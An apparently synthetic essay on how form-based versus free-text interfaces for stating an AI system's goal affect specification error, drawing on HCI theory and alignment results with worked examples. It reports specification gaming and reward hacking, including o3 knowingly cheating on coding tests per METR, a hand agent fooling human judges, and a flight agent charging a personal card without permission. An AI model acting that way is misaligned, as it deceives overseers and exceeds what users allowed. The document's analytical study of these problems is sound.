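# Forms or Free Text: How the Interface for Stating an AI System's Goal Affects Specification Gaming

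## Interfaces, goals and specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). The paper illustrates this with a well-documented case in which researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a numerical reward, and they based part of the reward on the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm turned the red brick over, which raised its bottom face without putting it on the blue brick.

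Anyone who gives an AI system a task supplies a specification, which is all the text, settings, scores and tests the system receives that determine what counts as success. Chatbot users mostly supply a free-text prompt, an instruction typed in ordinary language into an open box. Structured input panels, an older convention in software, collect the instruction through fixed fields, menus, sliders or guided questions. Researchers in human-computer interaction study how each interface affects what a person manages to convey. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, study what happens when a system optimises an imperfectly stated goal. Together, the two fields raise the question of whether a panel reduces specification error, which is any difference between the specification and what the person wants, or moves it elsewhere.

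The instruction in the brick story was quite precise, so vagueness doesn't explain the failure. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, built the reward from a table of components, each with a description and a number: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it, and 1.00 for stacking it, plus some smoothly varying amounts for getting closer. The grasping entry treated the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, because the arm would have to be holding it at that height. In one version the researchers calculated this reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and that reasoning no longer held. Height was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim, and this one bad entry was enough to spoil an otherwise sensible table. In another version the agent did not stack the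 brick at all, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward.

The researchers used the table because the arm made no progress on the full task when they rewarded only a finished stack, which random movement almost never produces. The components made the task learnable but also gave the researchers more entries to get wrong. They found that the arm could also learn from the reward for a finished stack alone if they started it at various points along a successful attempt. According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller description of the outcome would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Designers easily miss one such condition, and a formal result shows that under certain assumptions an optimiser will sacrifice whatever aims the objective omits.

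Rewards are only part of a specification. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues trace cases like this to assumptions that designers did not write down because they had not thought of them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning, similarly distinguishes systems that game a flawed training signal from systems that break constraints of the environment that the developers had thought were firm. Its case studies suggest that foundation models, the large models trained on internet-scale data, have not eliminated the problem and can make it worse. Researchers remembered these anecdotes because they were surprising, so the collection is good evidence of how widely gaming occurs across subfields but not of how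 often it occurs.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) report in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that every frontier model they tested gamed its specification in most of their eight settings. They count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. They also note that writers use "reward hacking" inconsistently. Some use it only for exploits that a model finds during training, while others use it for any exploitation of a score, which makes it a synonym for specification gaming.

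### Misreading the aim, or overriding it

In older cases of specification gaming, agents seem not to have known what their designers intended. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the designers wanted an agent to finish the course quickly, and they gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the way. The agent went round in circles hitting the same blocks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that this agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played, so it had no way of telling that it was cheating.

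That explanation fits language models less well. After o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, produced a plan to cheat on a programming task, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its actions were in line with what users wanted. An answer given afterwards is also limited evidence about what steered the action at the time. METR had better evidence for a small sample. OpenAI shared stretches of the model's written reasoning that an automated classifier had flagged, and METR's reviewers confirmed that the model was reasoning about the cheat as it went. METR allows that a model might treat such tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

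If a system misreads the aim, a better prompt or an extra field can supply the missing information. If the system can already state the aim but pursues the score anyway, more information about the aim doesn't address the problem. A panel might still help in that case, but only by changing the score or the test, and most panels that ordinary users see change neither.

### Norman's two gulfs

The user faces different problems, and the standard terms for them are decades older than language models. *The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013), a revised edition of a 1988 book, describes two gulfs that people face when they use a device. The gulf of execution is the distance between what the person wants and the actions the device allows. The gulf of evaluation is the effort it takes to tell whether the device did what the person wanted. Designers narrow the first with visible cues, constraints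 and sensible layouts, and the second with feedback. A good conceptual model, meaning a simple, workable picture of how the device operates, helps with both.

The first chapter of Norman (2013), *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, describes an ordinary refrigerator with two compartments and two controls, one labelled "freezer" and the other "refrigerator". It had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so each control affected both temperatures. If the freezer was too cold and the fresh food was just right, the labels would suggest turning only the freezer control. According to the manual, the owner should wait 24 hours after any adjustment for the temperature to settle, so an owner who followed the labels would choose the wrong action and have to wait a day to find out.

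The refrigerator's controls are a very simple structured input panel. Norman blames the false picture that the controls suggest, while Essence of Software's *Conceptual models* argues that the refrigerator lacks suitable controls. Norman comes close to conceding this, because even with the correct model in mind, he could not set the temperatures accurately when nothing revealed which control did which job. The objection separates two faults that look alike from the outside. A panel can have a field with a misleading label, which a better label would fix, or it can lack a field that the person needs, which better labels would not fix.

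### What changes with a prompt box

Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because a prompt box has no controls to decipher and users no longer have to translate an intention into a sequence of commands. They say the gulf of evaluation may grow, however, because the output varies from one run to the next and users have to read and judge it. In their account, designers shift the burden from execution to evaluation by removing structure from the interface.

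Their main example is a user who types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets something generic. The user wanted a heartwarming toast for a best friend's retirement party, about five minutes long, with a joke and good wishes for the golf course. The text box would have accepted all of these details, but the user had not worked them out or had not thought to include them. Norman's account of action has seven stages (form a goal, plan, specify the actions, perform them, perceive the result, interpret it, compare it with the goal), and interface research mostly took the early, intention-forming part for granted. A designer can make a good "Bold" button without asking why a writer wants bold type, but in a prompt the intention is nearly all the user contributes.

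Subramonyam and colleagues add a third gulf, the gulf of envisioning, which is the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with them. The person may not know what the task should be (the capability gap), how to instruct the model (the instruction gap), or what to expect back (the intentionality gap). *Envisioning* (Subramonyam and Seifert, 2025) swaps the first and last names, so the descriptions are safer to use than the labels. It also makes the stronger claim that envisioning replaces the gulf of execution.

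Envisioning is hard partly because people find out what a task involves by doing it. Someone who explains how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one tends to leave out steps they would have remembered while making it. A user who asks a model to write a speech such as a toast loses those reminders, and has no plan of their own to judge the draft against. The first draft may then become an anchor for everything after it. If this is right, a poorly formed aim weakens both the prompt and the user's check of the result. The argument is theoretical and relies on older psychology, such as a study in which artists who spent longer handling and rearranging the objects for a still life produced more original drawings. Such work supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how much error it causes in prompts.

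*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different division, based on the observation that users of modern AI describe an outcome and leave the operations to the system. It distinguishes three kinds of alignment that the user and the system need. Specification alignment is agreement on what to do, process alignment is agreement on how to do it, and evaluation alignment means helping the user verify and understand what the system produced. For the request "Write a TODO app", specification alignment would settle the language and features, process alignment would settle the code libraries and coding style, and evaluation alignment might consist of running the app in a sandbox where the user can try it.

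Each has a matching gulf. The specification gulf corresponds roughly to Norman's gulf of execution, and the validation gulf to his gulf of evaluation. The process gulf spans both, since a user may want to steer the system's method beforehand and inspect it afterwards. Norman meant good design to bridge his two gulfs, but Terry and colleagues think all three of theirs may be impossible to bridge fully for sufficiently advanced systems. Even a system that understood the user perfectly could produce work the user cannot check.

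They also say that they limit their coverage of specification gaming. That is a reasonable choice of scope, but it leaves out how the two literatures connect. They consider a user with an interface to a system that might misinterpret the user's goal, while Krakovna and colleagues' essay considers a professional designer of reward functions whose optimiser will exploit a mistake. A person filling in a form for a capable AI agent has both problems.

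The position paper *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) extends the three alignments to agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as answering. It adds adaptation (what the agent should carry forward from earlier interactions) and recalibration (how people adjust their trust and expectations). In its example, a traveller asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference. In one version, the agent finds that the company payment account has expired, uses the traveller's saved personal card without asking, and reports only that it has booked the flight. The flight itself is fine, but the agent treated permission to book as permission to choose who pays.

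### Between the open box and the panel

Most real products fall somewhere between free-text prompts and structured panels. Midjourney, an image generator, has a text box, but users can also set parameters such as "chaos", which controls how varied the images are. Terry and colleagues observe that nothing in the interface shows what a particular value will do before the user tries it, so even a structured control can be hard to predict. PromptPaint, a research system, lets users blend several text prompts like paint on a palette. Templates are closer to the panel end, since the user fills in set slots, though still in words.

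Guided questions also fall between forms and free text. Subramonyam and colleagues propose a "prompt prompter", a tool that would detect what a request lacks, such as the intended audience, and ask for it. Long and Chilton's flight agent does much the same when it asks whether a LaGuardia flight under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., would work. The agent has turned the traveller's two loose adjectives into an airport, a price ceiling and a time window, in effect drafting a form and filling it in. The traveller can then correct it with a reply such as "JFK is fine if it saves at least $100", a trade-off that an ordinary form with separate boxes for airport and price could not record.

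An interface can also add structure after the user makes a request. Terry and colleagues describe a spreadsheet tool that writes code from a plain-language request and then shows the user an editable description of what the code does. Participants in a study of the tool found the description useful for understanding the code and for debugging. The structure in this tool helps users check the code at least as much as it helps them express what they want.

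Prompt friction and the choice set both vary along the range. Prompt friction is the effort and delay between having an aim and submitting a usable instruction. It need not rise steadily towards the panel end, since choosing from a short menu can be quicker than writing a paragraph. The choice set is the options available to a person when giving the instruction. A panel makes these options visible, which helps people who would not have thought of them, but it also limits people to the listed options, which hurts anyone whose aim is not among them.

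### Where error can enter

Something can go wrong at any of five stages between a person's wish and the final result. The flight request, with some details added, illustrates them.

1. Forming the aim. The traveller has not decided how much extra ground travel a cheaper fare is worth. An interface cannot collect a preference that does not exist yet, though a question may lead the person to form one.
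2. Expressing it. The traveller has a preference that never reaches the specification, because the prompt omits it or the form has no field for it.
3. Interpretation by the system. The traveller meant a nearby airport by "convenient", and the agent looks for a short flight. A slider marked "convenience" would leave the same ambiguity behind a number.
4. Optimisation. The agent searches for whatever scores best and finds a fare just under the ceiling, with the baggage fee outside it.
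5. Checking the result. The traveller reads "Your flight is confirmed" and looks no further.

Norman's seven stages all describe what the person does. Interpretation and optimisation happen inside the system, where the user usually sees little of them. The distinction drawn from METR's cases is between failures at these two steps. A system that misreads the aim fails at interpretation, while one that can state the aim and still pursues the score fails at optimisation. DeepMind's safety researchers drew a similar but coarser distinction, which Analytics India Magazine summarises as the ideal specification (the wishes), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (the behaviour).

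The stages are not independent. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification, while a poorer algorithm would have missed that solution and stayed closer to the intended outcome. The same mistake on a form can therefore do more harm when the system behind it improves. A check also becomes part of the specification once a system optimises against it. In one experiment, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it.

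Interface designers have long suspected that difficulty moves about in this way. *The Law of Conservation of Complexity* presents Tesler's law, formulated around 1984, which holds that every application has "an inherent amount of irreducible complexity" that the user, the application's developer or the platform's developer must deal with. Laws of UX's *Tesler's law* adds that past a certain point designers can only move complexity elsewhere. The law is a maxim about complexity and need not hold for errors. For example, a menu of airports that stops a traveller from typing the wrong code removes that mistake without leaving anyone else to deal with it.

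Whether structure reduces error or relocates it has to be settled case by case. Structure reduces error if the total across the five stages falls, and relocates it if error falls at expression but rises at another stage. Both can happen together, as when a panel removes a lot of error from the instruction and adds a little at checking. Adding up the errors from each stage is not really possible because the stages have no common unit. The best available measure of the total is usually how far the final result lies from what the person wanted, including any faults the person failed to notice.

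Suppose a user requests a toast for Taylor through a form with fields for audience, length and tone, but not for golf. The completed form gives more details than "Write a toast for Taylor". However, the user might have mentioned golf in an open text box, and might read the draft less carefully because the form looked thorough. An experiment that scores only the instruction would record an improvement even if both were true.

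## Theory: what happens to aims that a panel leaves out

A toast form with no golf field leaves golf out of the specification, and so does the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor". Since every specification leaves something out, the outcome depends heavily on what the system does to the things left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this with a deliberately simple agent. A person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. They give a robot a proxy that includes only J of these attributes (J < L), and the robot keeps changing the world in whatever way raises the proxy. Limited resources prevent it from raising every attribute at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

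The model's results apply whether the J attributes reach the robot through J fields on a panel or through a sentence in a prompt that mentions them. The interfaces differ in who picks the attributes and when. A panel's designer picks them in advance for every user, while someone typing a prompt picks them each time and may forget some.

### How an optimiser uses up what nobody mentioned

By Theorem 1, if the world settles at some final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resource on an attribute the proxy does mention. That would raise the proxy, so the world would not yet have settled. The robot takes resources from unmentioned attributes because lowering them does not reduce the proxy.

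An attribute at its floor need not be a disaster if the floor is tolerable. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the person does end up badly off:

- For any level of utility, the states that are feasible and at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- The floor of at least one unmentioned attribute is low enough.

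If the compactness condition holds, then for any level of utility, however bad, there is a floor low enough that optimising the proxy brings the person's utility to that level or below. Without the condition, this is not guaranteed, because the robot can then push some proxy as high as it will go while utility keeps returning to a decent level. Diminishing returns make the condition likely to hold, because each further unit of an attribute tends to add less utility for the resource it takes.

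Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, as it does whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

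The illustration below is adapted from that example. Utility is a + b + c + d, the squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100, and each attribute has a floor of zero. The world starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), where utility is 16, and the robot's goal, set through a panel with two fields, is to maximise a + b.

Suppose the robot raises a and b evenly, lowers c and d evenly when it has to, and wastes nothing. The starting squares add up to only 80, so it begins by using the slack, which takes a and b to 3.7 and utility to 19.5. After that it can raise a and b only by lowering c and d. At first this still increases utility, because c and d are larger, so a unit of either takes up more of the limit. Utility reaches its highest possible value, 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the robot continues until c and d are zero and a and b are about 7.1. Utility is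 then 14.1, which is less than the person started with.

| Fields in the panel | Final state | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| One (a) | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| Two (a, b) | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| Three (a, b, c) | (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0) | 17.3 |
| Four (a, b, c, d) | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

With one or two fields, the person ends up worse off than if the robot had stayed switched off, but with three they end up better off. This is because even a drop to the minimum of zero is a smaller loss than the gain in the other attributes.

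Lower floors change that. The model requires a limit that rises with every attribute, but a sum of squares does so only above zero, so we assume that each unit an attribute falls below zero frees one unit of the limit. With floors at −10, the two-field panel ends at −4.5 and the three-field panel at 8.2, while the four-field panel still ends at 20. Even a floor of −2 leaves the three-field panel below the starting 16. One missing field can therefore do more harm than two would, if the attribute it leaves out can get much worse. The floor is fairly high for a forgotten golf joke, but an agent with access to someone's credit card can push some attributes a long way down.

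### A complete panel with the wrong weights

The four-field panel reaches 20 only because it weights the fields correctly. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful and suggests that the problem extends to applied decision theory in general. One of Neth's criticisms is that the original model considers only proxies with missing attributes. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this criticism in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, where they study proxies that depend on every attribute the person cares about but trade them off at the wrong rates.

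Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the feasible states are bounded, optimizing some proxy of this kind lowers utility to a given level if and only if the frontier contains a point with utility that low. Their example is a restaurant agent that is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. It buys the ingredients, so it can make many cheap meals or fewer good ones. Under some weightings, the agent does best by serving as many meals as possible and giving up satisfaction entirely, even though satisfaction adds to its reward.

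In the four-attribute illustration, a user who set the slider for a at 10 and left the other three at 1 would end at 12.8, which is worse than the result from the two-field panel with correct weights. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but not that anyone is likely to produce one. A strong optimiser would also at least reach the frontier, so it would waste nothing. Experiments are needed to show how well people set weights.

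Fields for setting minimums are more forgiving. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives each requirement its own threshold and counts it as satisfied once performance reaches that threshold. Exceeding the threshold adds no credit, so extra success on one requirement cannot make up for failure on another. If the user in the illustration asked the robot to maximise a + b while keeping c and d at 4 or more, utility would end at 19.7, but the user would still need to know that c and d were worth protecting.

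### Revising the proxy

In the illustration, the two-field panel works well at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this with what they call sensitivity, which is roughly the change in utility per unit of resource put into an attribute. At the start, a and b each have a sensitivity of 0.25 and c and d each have about 0.08, so moving resources from c and d to a and b raises utility. When all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and moving more resources in the same direction lowers utility.

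Theorem 3 turns this into a procedure. If the proxy includes the J attributes with the highest current sensitivity, any increase in the proxy also increases true utility, as long as the world stays close to its present state. The person lets the robot work for a short time, checks the result, and then changes the proxy or switches the robot off. In the illustration, someone who checked at the right moment would stop at 20.

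The procedure relies on strong assumptions. The robot must be efficient, meaning it lowers an unmentioned attribute only in exchange for a gain in the proxy. Otherwise it could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to the interval between reviews, and it must not interfere with the person's ability to revise the proxy. Finally, the person must be able to see that c and d are falling, which is again a problem of the gulf of evaluation.

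Another approach is to have the robot keep every unmentioned attribute at its initial value. In the illustration, this yields 19.5, almost the maximum, without revising the proxy. It is difficult to build because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed. If the robot does this and the proxy is also repeatedly updated to mention the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best possible state.

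These results support using interfaces that let people change their minds, such as a chat window, over forms that close on submission. They don't show that text itself is better than fields. A panel that showed new fields as the situation changed would work just as well for the procedure, and might remind users of attributes they had stopped watching.

### What a choice reveals depends on the alternatives

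So far the robot has taken the proxy at face value. It could instead treat the instruction as something a person chose, and ask what sort of person would have chosen it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single formula for doing this with many kinds of human input, including demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and switching the robot off. If r is the reward function that describes what the person wants and C is the choice set, the probability that they pick option c is

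P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Here r(c) stands for the expected reward of the behaviour that option c leads to, since an utterance or a button press has no reward of its own. The number β measures how reliably people choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best option. The robot starts with a prior belief about r and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing the choice. All the options the person passed over appear in the denominator, so they affect what the robot should conclude.

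The choice set is sometimes explicit, as when a person sees two robot trajectories and picks one, but often it is implicit. Someone who demonstrates a task or types a prompt has in some sense chosen from all the demonstrations or prompts they could have given. Jeon and colleagues point out that implicit sets let a robot learn from options nobody could list, but that the robot may assume the wrong set and draw the wrong conclusion.

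The same reasoning explains some ordinary features of language. A robot that stands still complies with "Do not go into the water". But a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so, and a robot that considers what else the person could have said can work this out. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation, as opposed to literal interpretation.

A second example applies the formula to a panel, using invented rewards. A user cares about either quality or cost, and the system initially treats the two as equally likely. It can do the work in three ways.

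| What the user cares about | Thorough | Cheap | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The panel offers only "cheap" and "fast", and the user picks "cheap". With β = 1, a system that accounts for the panel's options calculates that a user who cares about quality would pick "cheap" 73% of the time, and a user who cares about cost would pick it 88% of the time. Because both would probably pick "cheap", the probability the system assigns to the user caring about cost rises only from 50% to 55%.

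If the system wrongly assumes that all three options were available, it infers that a user who cared about quality would have picked "thorough", and would have picked "cheap" only 11% of the time. A user who cared about cost would have picked "cheap" 84% of the time. The system's belief that the user cares about cost therefore rises to 88%, because it mistakes the designer's omission of an option for the user's preference.

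In this case the best guess stays the same despite the mistake, since "cheap" has the highest expected reward unless the probability that quality matters is above 60%. But the mistake lowers the expected value of asking. Suppose the system can still do thorough work even though the panel never offered it. A question that settled what the user cares about would add about 0.9 to the expected reward at 55% confidence, but only about 0.2 at 88%. If asking carries any penalty, the overconfident system is more likely to go ahead without checking.

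### How costly a wrong choice set is

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, worked out which errors of this kind do the most damage. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet that held more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

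They classified errors by how the set of options the robot assumes the person had relates to the person's real set, and by whether the best option across both sets was open to the person. They then ran 24 simulated trials of each class, using four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated human picked the best route from a limited set, and a simulated robot inferred the reward from that route and planned its own. Regret is how much worse the robot did, by the true reward, than it would have done with the right choice set.

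| Class | Set the robot assumes | Where the best option is | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the real set | In both sets | 0.04 |
| A2 | The real set plus extra options | In both sets | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlaps the real set | In both sets | −0.001 |
| B2 | The real set plus extra options | Only in the assumed set | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlaps the real set | Only in the assumed set | 2.059 |

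The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often left the robot's behaviour no worse. Negative regret means that the error helped, usually by making the robot more confident of something true. B3 stands out because of a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In that class the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the robot assumes. When that happens, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. In one example the person had only poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, and inferred that the person liked long routes and lava.

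The panel in the second illustration belongs to B2 if the user cares about quality, because the best option was missing from the real set. If the user cares about cost, the panel belongs to A2, and the system's mistake happens to move its belief in the right direction.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This is sensible advice for a robot that has to guess, but it can still mislead. Assuming too large a set usually made the robot underconfident in the gridworlds, but it makes the system overconfident in the illustration. Freedman and colleagues also acknowledge that using randomly generated choice sets limits how far their averages apply to real interfaces.

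A panel has an advantage here, because the software can pass the list of options to the system along with the user's selection. With a text box, nobody knows which prompts the user considered, and users who don't know what a model can do will have considered fewer than the system might assume. But the list on the screen is only an upper bound on what the user considered, since some users will have missed an option in a long menu. Even a small mismatch can matter. In a separate test, the simulated human considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people take "goal" to mean the end. The robot's set of routes also included one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and the regret was 0.666.

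Many products combine form fields with an open text box, so users also choose which one to use. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and argue that a robot should learn from it. For example, someone who turns a robot off has chosen not to correct it or explain what was wrong. Similarly, a user who ignores a dropdown and types a paragraph gives the system some evidence that none of the listed options fits. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations of which input to request, demonstrations were most informative early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons between two options became more useful later for fine-tuning. This suggests starting with free text and then narrowing down with menus, although they tested neither prompts nor forms.

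### Treating the entry as evidence

The same approach applies to a reward function that a designer writes by hand. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, so a designer is more likely to write a particular reward the better it would work in those situations by the designer's true standard. The robot uses this assumption to infer a range of true rewards that could explain the written one.

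"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target. The designer expects only grass and dirt, and writes a reward that keeps the robot off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which the designer forgot about. A robot that takes the reward literally drives through the lava if that is the quickest route. A robot using inverse reward design takes into account that the training environment had no lava, so a reward that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there. It therefore can't conclude that lava is harmless.

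If the robot plans for the average of the possible rewards, it behaves as if it were sure of the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had it plan for the worst case among a sample of possible rewards. In grid maps where lava covered 5% of the test environment and none of the training environment, this robot entered lava less often than the literal one. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, a simple stand-in for specification gaming. It did less well when a classifier sorted the terrain into the known types before the robot saw it, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

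Inverse reward design changes how an agent interprets a field missing from a panel. Suppose a flight form has no field for baggage fees because its designer considered only fares with free baggage. A literal agent would treat the fees as irrelevant. An agent using inverse reward design would conclude that the form doesn't show how much the traveller minds them, and would either avoid fares with baggage fees or ask the traveller. Later experiments have applied this kind of inference to sliders that people set themselves.

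An agent can recover missing aims in this way only if it knows which situations the designer had in mind and its range of possible rewards includes something close to the true one. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that using the uncertainty to ask follow-up questions would work better. The method also relies on the written reward because an engineer chose it with the training environment in mind. Someone filling in a form for the first time has usually not watched the system act on different settings, so their entries are less reliable, and the system should draw weaker conclusions from them.

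### When an incomplete proxy is safe

Designers would have a simpler task if they could find incomplete proxies that were safe to optimise literally. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this kind of safety by comparing policies, which are rules for how the agent acts. A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

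They illustrate this with a cleaning robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner asks only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. If the owner asks only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The same applies to coarse weights. Treating the rooms as equal is safe if they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together. As a rule of thumb, an owner can leave out details that together matter less than any single detail the owner includes.

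That safety is lost if the robot can also act at random. Asked for the attic and the bedroom, it would rank a 10% chance of cleaning the attic above certainly cleaning the kitchen, but the owner would not. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. Suppose the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that the agent can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction. Then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because those contain an open set too.

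Theorem 2 states that when the list of policies is finite, some unhackable proxy always exists that differs from the true reward and is not constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof used without stating. Each policy has a set of visit counts, which record how often it is expected to take each action in each state, and these sets must not all lie on a single line. The correction is minor and does not change the broader conclusion.

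For panels, the list that matters is the list of policies the system can follow. A menu with three options restricts what the user can ask for, but an agent that receives "cheap" may still have thousands of ways to carry out the request, so Theorem 1 is a better guide to its situation. If each option triggers one fixed procedure, as the buttons on a washing machine do, the list of policies is finite. Even then, Theorem 2 guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and the designer still has to find it.

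Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because a proxy counts as hackable even if no training process would ever find the policies that cause trouble. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a later, looser definition. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts a proxy as hackable if optimising it fully leaves the person worse off than the reference policy would. In the four-attribute illustration, with the starting state as the reference, the three-field panel fails the strict standard because utility falls from 20 to 17.3 as the proxy rises, but it passes the looser one because 17.3 is still above the starting utility of 16. The two-field panel fails both. Most users would probably find the looser standard closer to what they mean by a safe form, though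 the three-field user still ends up with less than they could have had.

### Can background knowledge fill the gaps?

An obvious objection to applying these results to current AI systems is that a language model has much more information about people's aims than the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which has only the proxy. If someone asks a language model for a retirement toast, it will usually write something warm even without a field for warmth, because it has learned from a vast amount of text what people want from toasts. If models can fill gaps this well, a panel with twenty fields may make prompting much more laborious while adding very little information.

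This argument is right about many omissions, but it applies to forms as well as free text, because a language model can use the same background knowledge to fill in whatever a form left out. Free text has an advantage only when the person knows something that the model would get wrong by default. Most retirement toasts don't mention golf, so a model couldn't infer from general knowledge that this one should, but the person can add it to an open box in three words. Free text therefore works well when the person is aware of the unusual aims and leaves out only ordinary ones. A panel works better when the designer foresaw an unusual aim that the person wouldn't think to mention. For example, few travellers would think to say which card an agent should use if the company account had expired.

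The interface also affects what a model can infer from an omission. If a user leaves golf out of a free-text box, that is weak evidence that they don't want it or hadn't thought of it, because they could have mentioned it. The omission is not evidence of either if they were filling in a form with no place for golf. Even a model with good background knowledge can still make the mistake in the second illustration if it isn't told what the form contained.

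Background knowledge does not help if the system knows the aim and pursues the score anyway, as o3 appeared to do in METR's tests. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent partly in this position. It divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluation covers. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives its behaviour, and the person's true aim drives the rest. The agent therefore weights an uncovered dimension at only (1 − λ) times its true importance, while the evaluation adds weight to the covered ones. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the uncovered dimensions whenever λ is above zero. The argument adapts a 1991 result by economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that employees shift their effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

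The proof shows that there is a loss but not that it is large. The four-attribute illustration can indicate the size, since it fits the proof's model if each attribute's value is the square root of the effort put into it. In the two-field panel, with the evaluation weighting a and b at their true importance, a system that cares only about the proxy ends with a utility of 14.1. If the system instead gives the evaluation and the true aim equal influence (λ = 0.5), utility ends at 19.0, so even this partial regard for the unlisted aims recovers most of the loss. At λ = 0.9, where the evaluation has most of the influence, utility ends at 15.5, below the starting 16. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on how much weight a system gives to what it knows, and λ has to come from measurements of behaviour. Tests of AI models provide some evidence that they ignore aims they know about.

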